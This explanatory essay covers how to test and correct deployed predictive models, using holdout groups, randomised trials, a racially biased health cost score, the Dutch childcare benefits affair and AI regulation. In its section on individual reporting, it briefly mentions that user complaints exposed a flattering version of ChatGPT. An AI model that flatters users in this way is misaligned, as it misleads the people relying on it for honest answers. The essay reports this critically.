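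The lender in the earlier example refused 400 of its 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom would have repaid. Suppose it now accepts 40 of the 400 at random. On average, 30 repay and 10 default. Each of the 40 represents ten refused applicants, so the lender can estimate that about 300 of the 400 would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, the experiment costs $7,000.

Half of the refused applicants belonged to a group in which only 10 out of 200 would have defaulted. The random sample includes about 20 people from this group, and one default among 20 is compatible with a true default rate from 0.1% to 25%. Lending to the group is profitable only if the rate is below 9.1%. After ten rounds of 1,000 applicants, the lender would have accepted about 200 people from the group and seen about 10 defaults, which narrows the range to 2% to 9%. This is just enough to justify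 lending to the group, provided the lender didn't pick it out of dozens after seeing the results. The experiment would have cost $70,000, which lending to the group would earn back in about eight rounds.

The lender can reduce the cost by accepting applicants near the cutoff more often than very risky ones. It then has to record each applicant's chance of acceptance and weight each outcome by the inverse of that chance, so someone accepted with a 20% chance counts as five people and someone accepted with a 2% chance counts as fifty.

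Guessing the missing outcomes is cheaper but less useful. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) added inferred outcomes for selected refused applicants to a credit model's data and found only modest potential for improvement. Correcting the estimate of how well a model would perform on all applicants was more useful. Using the corrected estimate to decide how many people to accept raised profit by about 8%.

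Random checks can also reveal what an automated reviewer misses. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of language models that grade medical notes written by other AI systems. The graders were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, such as the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. Clinicians who read only the flagged notes would rarely see these omissions, so the paper recommends that they also review a random sample of unflagged notes, without knowing the grader's verdict. If 6 out of 300 had a serious omission, the rate would be about 2%. For one vendor's system, which drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, that rate would mean roughly 20,000 faulty notes weekly. The review takes clinicians' time but adds no risk to patients.

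### Outcomes without the model

A holdout group is a random sample of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and the hospital retrains the model only on the holdout group's records. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues stress in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) that patients who received a score but no treatment can't serve as the holdout group. They aren't a random sample, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

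The hospital has to choose the size of the holdout group carefully. In the earlier retraining example, treatment cut complication risk from 40% to 10%, but retraining on everyone led to an average of 25 complications per 100 patients. The hospital could instead keep its 30% cutoff for treatment, leave a holdout group untreated each year, and use that group's complication rate as the next year's forecast.

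| Patients a year | Holdout group | Chance that the next forecast is too low to trigger treatment | Average complications per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 38% | 23 |
| 100 | 20 | 25% | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 26 |
| 10,000 | 200 | Under 1% | 11 |

A small holdout group gives unreliable forecasts, but enlarging it leaves more people untreated. With only 100 patients a year, even the best group size is barely better than retraining on everyone. With 10,000 patients, a holdout group of 2% brings complications close to the 10 per 100 that treating everybody would achieve. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues found that the best size grows with the square root of the population if a model's squared error falls in proportion to the amount of data. A health service with four times as many patients would then need a holdout group only twice as large.

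The researchers applied their method to ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, they estimated that the best holdout group would be about 10,300 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6%. Their figures imply perhaps 15 to 35 additional cases of pre-eclampsia in that group. These are rough estimates, partly because they had to use synthetic data to work out how the score improves with data from more patients.

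### Whether predictions affect outcomes

Before building a holdout group, a hospital may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving each case one of two predictions at random, letting people act on it, and comparing the outcomes. The two groups are alike on average except for the prediction, so a difference larger than chance would produce means that the predictions changed the outcomes. Simply comparing patients who had favorable and unfavorable forecasts wouldn't show this, because a competent forecaster gives unfavorable forecasts to patients who would do badly anyway.

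They also give a formula for the minimum number of cases in each group, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions:

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*p*₀ + *p*₁) − (*p*₀ + *p*₁)²] / [2(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²]

The result of a chi-squared test, a standard comparison of two rates, is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 3.841. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.75 and the denominator is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so *N* is 3.841 × 37.5, or about 144.

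| Outcome rates | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 144 | About 290 |
| 22% and 20% | About 3,190 | About 6,510 |

The formula gives the sample size at which a difference of the expected size would be just significant. Chance makes the observed difference smaller than expected about half the time, so a study of this size has only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance requires about twice as many cases. Detecting a difference one fifth as large requires more than 20 times as many, so a hospital with few patients could not detect a small effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of rates that a given sample can't reliably separate "regions of indistinguishability".

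The researchers found no dataset made for studying this effect, so they used records from a Japanese online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. This is a fair test of the statistics, but an item's position on a page isn't really a prediction about the shopper.

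Like a calibration check, the test can miss effects that cancel out on average, no matter how large the sample is. A positive result also doesn't show whether the model's real predictions do more good than harm.

### Whether using the model helps

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomising individual patients would need fewer people, but a doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may start to treat the other half differently too.

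Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.01, a trial needs about twice as many patients.

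A trial in Wales shows why accuracy isn't enough. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) tested PRISM, a score that uses 37 facts about a patient to predict their risk of emergency admission to hospital in the next year. General practices were supposed to use it to find high-risk patients and help them stay well. In this stepped wedge trial, all 32 practices began without the score and received it in a random order, so the researchers could compare practices that had it with those still waiting.

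Across 230,099 patients, emergency admissions rose by about 1% with PRISM, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Health service costs rose by £76 per patient per year (95% interval £46 to £106). Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that this benefited patients or the health service.

The trial is better evidence about the whole programme than about the score. Staff logged in only about eight times per practice, mostly to print lists of patients for a separate payment scheme. That scheme didn't require practices to identify high-risk patients until they had PRISM, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the extra work. The results for the 5% of patients at highest risk are also unclear, because their adjusted admission rates fell slightly on the ordinary scale but rose on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used for their main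 analysis.

Other trials have had much better results. CONCERN is an early warning system based on nurses' observations. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* cites a cluster-randomised trial of the system published in April 2025. According to AMIA, a medical informatics association, CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 35.6%, the risk of sepsis by 7.5% and the average hospital stay by more than half a day. If 2% of patients would otherwise die, this would lower the figure to about 1.3%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a warning system, so the trial is worth repeating in other hospitals. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested alerts that used recordings of the heart's electrical activity to warn physicians about patients at high risk of death. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients,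 and it met its primary outcome.

The response to a warning may explain part of the difference between these trials and PRISM. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, describes monitoring as including detecting the risk, passing on the warning and treating the patient. The Welsh practices received a risk score and some suggestions but had to decide for themselves what to do for each patient.

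### When nobody can randomise

A hospital that can't randomise can still learn something from its ordinary records if it logs what staff did for each patient. Suppose nurses visit 80% of sicker patients and 20% of healthier ones after discharge, and a visit halves a patient's risk of readmission.

| Patients | Visited | Readmitted after a visit | Not visited | Readmitted without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
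| 100 sicker | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 healthier | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The bottom row makes the visits look useless because the nurses mostly visited the sicker patients. One correction is to model the outcome under each action. In the records, the risk of readmission without a visit is 40% for sicker patients and 10% for healthier ones, so 50 of the 200 would be readmitted if nobody had a visit. The same calculation gives 25 if everyone had one.

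Weighting gives the same answer. A fifth of the sicker patients went without a visit, so each unvisited sicker patient counts as five people. Each unvisited healthier patient counts as 1.25. That gives 8 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 50 readmissions if no one had been visited. With many facts about each patient, the first method relies on a good model of outcomes, and weighting relies on a good model of who gets a visit. If the two methods disagree, at least one of those models is probably wrong.

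Both methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the visit and the outcome. If nurses also favoured patients who lived alone, but the records didn't show who did, the estimates could be wrong. The methods also need some variation in treatment among similar patients. If nurses visited every sicker patient, the hospital would have no record of how such patients do without a visit. Variation between decision-makers can help, as it did with lenient and strict judges, but it shrinks as staff come to trust a model and follow it more closely.

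Keeping a good enough log is hard. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that most British health services lack the systems to record every intervention. Even a complete record of treatments might not show which ones clinicians chose because of the score. If there are only a few possible treatments, the hospital can estimate the risk under each one without knowing why it was chosen. But a family doctor can respond to a high risk of hospital admission in dozens of ways.

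Hospitals can also compare changes over time in departments that use a model with changes in departments that don't. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes how Verma and colleagues did this for CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that warns staff when patients are deteriorating. They compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine, before and after the alerts began, with 8,470 admissions to departments that never had them. If the death rate had fallen from 2.0% to 1.6% with the alerts and from 2.0% to 1.8% elsewhere, the estimated reduction due to the alerts would be 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4. This assumes that both kinds of department would have improved equally without the alerts.

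### Monitoring when the model changes outcomes

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a hospital model that predicts unplanned readmissions. Doctors could discharge a patient with or without an early follow-up appointment, and the model gave a separate forecast for each option. Suppose it forecasts a 40% risk without an appointment and 20% with one. If the doctor schedules the appointment, the hospital compares the outcome with the 20% forecast, so an appointment that prevents a readmission no longer counts against the model.

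The simulated monitors kept a running total of the model's errors and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. Because chance errors mostly cancel out, the total can reveal a small but lasting fault. Feng and colleagues tried monitoring the overall accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions, their accuracy within subgroups, and whether the forecasts were more extreme than the observed risks in any subgroup. Among the methods that allowed for feedback, checking for overly extreme forecasts was consistently the best at detecting a decline. A monitor that ignored feedback was the fastest when the decline affected everyone but could be among the slowest when it affected only some people.

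Checking for extreme forecasts needs no weights, so it works even when some patients nearly always get the same treatment. However, it can't reveal a wrong forecast for an option doctors never choose, and it may flag a small fault the model had from the start. Without randomisation, it also assumes there are no unrecorded causes.

Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the forecasts for patients with an appointment went wrong, but slowed it when the forecasts for patients without one went wrong. When doctors decided for themselves, they discharged more patients without an appointment than under randomisation, which provided more data about those patients.

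### The ethics of randomising

Withholding a useful score from a holdout group can harm patients, and Chislett and colleagues conclude that each model's risk must be judged separately. They think a holdout group could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because doctors have other information and any harm is likely to be small and slow. They would not allow one for the Epic sepsis model, because its patients are already in hospital and a missed warning could kill them.

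The sepsis argument assumes that the warnings help, but the first version of that model missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. As PRISM's results illustrate, nobody may know before a trial whether patients are better off with a score or without it. The best time to randomise is therefore before a hospital adopts a model. Researchers have managed to randomise even sepsis warnings, in a 2025 stepped wedge trial of electronic screening on hospital wards summarised by Critical Care Reviews. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of the same kind for a system that predicts cardiac arrest.

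A staggered rollout eventually gives every site the tool, and a health service may be unable to train everyone at once anyway. But once every site has the tool, there is no comparison group for detecting later errors. A permanent holdout group would solve this, but it would continue to disadvantage the patients in it. Holding out only volunteers would respect patients' wishes, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, and a model retrained on their data could be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also warn that holding patients out without their consent could damage trust in the health service.

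Random predictions are harder to defend, because they give doctors false information instead of leaving them to their usual judgment. Telling doctors that a randomly chosen coma patient won't recover would be indefensible. The test also requires deception, because doctors would ignore predictions they knew were random. A hospital can often avoid these problems by randomising the action instead of the prediction, and only ever adding care. For example, it could offer nurse visits to a random sample of patients with low scores to find out whether visits help some of them too.

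Stopping rules limit harm during a trial. Researchers decide in advance how much worse one group must do before they end the trial, and they set a strict standard for each check to limit false alarms. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly recommend setting criteria in advance for returning an AI system to its previous version. They would require stronger evidence for changes that could do more harm, affect more patients or be harder to reverse.

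A stopping rule can't prevent a harm that is too small for the trial to detect. If a model raises the death rate from 2% to 2.5%, a trial with 2,000 patients in each group has only about a one in five chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would require about 13,800 patients in each group. Yet if hospitals used the model for 100,000 patients, it would cause 500 more deaths.

Researchers should report the largest harm that their results can't rule out. Even if 40 patients died in each group of 2,000, the 95% interval would allow for almost nine additional deaths per 1,000 patients with the model. Hospitals could narrow that range by pooling their results, provided they tested the same version of the model and measured the same outcomes.

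## Whether institutions can correct a deployed model

A hospital that discovers a harmful error in its model still has to find the cause and get the error fixed. The assurance that users can correct a deployed model combines six separate claims, and correction is incomplete if any is false.

| What has to be true | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The error reaches someone | A lender loses no money when it refuses a good borrower |
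| Someone finds the cause | Fewer readmissions than forecast can mean good nursing or a bad model |
| Someone has the authority and motive to act | Louisiana's parole board can't make a barred prisoner eligible for a hearing |
| The repair works | Retraining on records the old model altered can make a model worse |
| People can manage in the meantime | Staff may have lost skills they stopped practising |
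| Someone can undo the harm already done | The patient has died |

If each of the six claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. But the claims aren't independent, since an organisation that ignores complaints probably also keeps poor records.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

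Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

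The developer had trained the score to predict the next year's medical costs, as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had more trouble getting care. So although the score predicted costs well, it was a poor measure of illness. Among patients in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a calibration check on costs would have found little wrong. The formula didn't use race, so checking for that wouldn't have helped either.

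Outsiders can rarely trace an error to its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs and outputs, knew what it was trained to predict, and could link the scores to patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. With only the scores and the health records, they could have found the disparity but would have had to guess at its cause.

The doctors who made the enrolment decisions hardly corrected it. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not significant in the article's test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

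The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Trained to predict | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
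| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. Correcting the model therefore required someone to decide what the programme was for.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new prediction target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

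This correction went about as well as any can be expected to, yet it still depended on outside researchers with unusually good data. An industry evaluation of ten widely used scores, including this one, could not have revealed the fault because it judged them by how well they predicted cost. The 84% also comes from a test on past records. When the article appeared, the manufacturer had not yet released the improvement, and a new version could not make up for the care that earlier patients had missed.

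### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 to 2019 the benefits office, a branch of the tax administration, used a model to help choose which applications to check by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the model worked. It compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen facts, such as the distance from home to the nursery. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores each month. A high score could delay a family's payments and lead to a demand for documents.

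The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) found that the office had never tested whether the model's risk indicators were valid or reliable. The model repeatedly selected people of non-Dutch origin, people on low incomes and single mothers. The office kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to its data. If these came mainly from applications the model had selected, the data would have included few of the applications it passed over, just as crime records that come only from police patrols miss crimes elsewhere. The office also shared the scores across the tax administration and with outside partners, so a doubtful score could damage a family's reputation elsewhere.

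But the model only helped choose whom to check, and officials decided what happened next. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes their approach in *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). A parent who couldn't prove the hours of care or the parental contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, even after an honest mistake. Some parents had to repay about €30,000 for a single year, and officials could reclaim allowances going back five years.

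The first large repayment demands dated from 2008 to 2010, before the model existed, so removing it wouldn't have ended the harm. Making it more accurate could have made things worse, because it would have found more parents with small gaps in their records. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of her own contribution. The model would be correct to flag her application, and she would have to repay the full €10,000.

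Many people knew something was wrong. According to a 2009 memo, staff felt uneasy about some cases but weren't allowed to depart from their instructions. Later, staff who checked the cases the model selected couldn't see why it had selected them. Parents could complain only through a call centre, and the Venice Commission says internal instructions from 2013 apparently told staff not to help the parents concerned. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

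In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the tax administration's chief legal adviser warned of serious problems in an internal memo. The government didn't actively offer the families compensation, and Parliament didn't receive the full memo until December 2020. People who could have acted on the error had been told about it, but they lacked the motive. An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives found that financial targets gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

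The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also had trouble getting accurate answers. In July 2017 the tax administration told it that nationality wasn't used to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this statement was incorrect or incomplete. From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, the model had used whether applicants were Dutch as an indicator. The regulator judged this unlawful and discriminatory. The office had removed the indicator in a routine update because it no longer improved the predictions, and would presumably have kept it if it still had.

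Between 2012 and 2019, officials judged 25,000 to 35,000 parents guilty of malice or gross negligence. A later review found 94% of these judgments unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, hadn't properly recorded their reasons or hadn't told the parents the grounds. Officials had therefore made very serious accusations without adequate support, though some of these parents may have made mistakes.

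The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Council of Europe's press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concludes that the rule-of-law mechanisms eventually worked, but the parliamentary inquiry warned that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow. The courts and Parliament did change the policy, but repayments made years later can't undo the effects on children who grew up in indebted families. Other problems took even longer to come out. According to a letter from the regulator, *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025), the government concluded only in 2025 that the tax administration's use of another risk model, RAM, had broken the privacy and security rules in force at the time.

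### Managing without the model

Switching off a faulty model is often the safest first step, as when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. But that depends on staff still being able to do the work as well as they did before they had the model.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage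 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Three months is too short to tell whether the loss would last or how quickly practice would reverse it. The study is decent evidence that skills can fade quickly, but its estimate of the size of the loss is weak.

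Switching off a faulty AI system can be the wrong choice if doctors have lost skill while using it. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had AI and in 32% with it, until a faulty update lowered that to 26%. A hospital that compared 26% with the original 28% would switch the system off. But if its doctors now found adenomas in only 22% of patients unaided, patients would be better off with the faulty system until the developer repaired it. Scheduling some sessions without AI would keep doctors in practice and let the hospital measure how well they do alone, although patients in those sessions would miss any benefit from the AI.

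### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The table matches the Act's main duties to the six claims.

| Part of correction | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Noticing the error | Developers must analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
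| Finding the cause | Systems must keep logs, and people affected by certain decisions can ask what part the system played |
| Authority to act | Overseers need training and authority, and must be able to override or stop the system |
| Repair | Developers must correct, disable, withdraw or recall systems that break the rules |
| Managing meanwhile | Backup plans are one suggested way to make a system robust |
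| Undoing harm | Compensation is left to other laws |

The Dutch model would probably have been high-risk under the Act. The staff using it would have needed enough information to interpret a score, and parents could have complained to an outside authority. A right to override the model wouldn't have been enough on its own, since people who override a model often make the results worse.

These protections do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

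In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI that counts as a device. It finalised guidance on planned changes to such devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will develop and test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided each one passes the tests in the plan. This could speed up repairs considerably, but the guidance is not binding and helps only with changes the manufacturer foresaw.

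It also wouldn't have helped with the health score, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for hospital administration from the definition of a device. Its examples include managing the health of patient populations and predicting future use of care from past insurance claims, which closely match what the score did.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise calls for more monitoring and updating for putting predictive accuracy first, though accuracy can improve while patients do worse. The criticism applies to much of the research literature. Guan and colleagues, for example, define a degraded model as one whose score on a measure such as the AUC has fallen by more than a set margin. An alarm based on that definition would not have gone off in the radiotherapy example.

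The criticism is only partly true of the AI Act, which defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose and also requires developers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer's monitoring under the Act could therefore include patients' survival, but the Act does not require developers to compare it with how patients would have fared without the system.

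For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act addresses feedback loops by requiring developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This covers a crime model that learns from the patrols it directs, but not the radiotherapy model, which harmed patients without any further learning. A separate duty to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs affect future inputs, should catch some bad retraining.

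The criticism applies more strongly to the FDA guidance, which relies mainly on tests of whether a changed model still performs well enough. Such tests are necessary because fixing one fault can cause another. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a change to language models' instructions that cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as measured by an AI grader. The change also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases the developers have never used, with assessors who don't know which version is which.

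But unused cases aren't enough if the old model affected their outcomes, for example by leading doctors to withdraw life support. The FDA guidance allows better evidence, such as a randomised trial, but a manufacturer can follow it without running one.

### Reports from the people affected

People who deal with a system may notice faults that its developer never thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) proposes letting these people report bad experiences to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on what it finds. Dai, Raji and colleagues, who wrote the paper, know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

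Their main model is the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later analysed the pooled reports and found that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single case could have revealed. By contrast, a US database of complaints about financial companies passes each complaint to the company for a response. A customer may get a refund without anyone noticing that the same thing happened to hundreds of others.

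Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media helped to expose the flattering version of ChatGPT, but only because the fault was widespread and easy to make fun of. Complaints about a fault that affects a few people in dull ways are much less likely to spread. It also matters who receives the reports. The Dutch parents had plenty to report, but their complaints went to the office that was demanding their money. A developer can investigate and repair a fault quickly, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body has less information and can't change the model, though it can apply legal or public pressure.

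Reports also come unevenly from different groups. Suppose a system affects 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| Group | People harmed | Share of them who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| B | 100 | 10% | 10 |

If Group B suffers twice as much harm as Group A but sends half as many reports, an organisation that judged harm by the number of reports would look for the fault in the wrong group. Dai and colleagues discuss methods that allow for some difference in reporting rates, but these depend on assumptions about how large the difference can be.

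Some people harmed by a model's errors will rarely report them. A patient whom the health score passed over may never have heard of the programme. A refused borrower doesn't know that similar applicants repaid their loans. Parents whom officials accused of fraud may be afraid to contact the government again, and patients who died after doctors withdrew life support can't report anything. An organisation can reach some of the people who don't report by contacting a random sample of everyone its model affected. If the Dutch benefits office had called 200 randomly chosen parents who faced repayment demands and checked their papers with them, it could have learned within weeks how many had to repay everything because of a small mistake.
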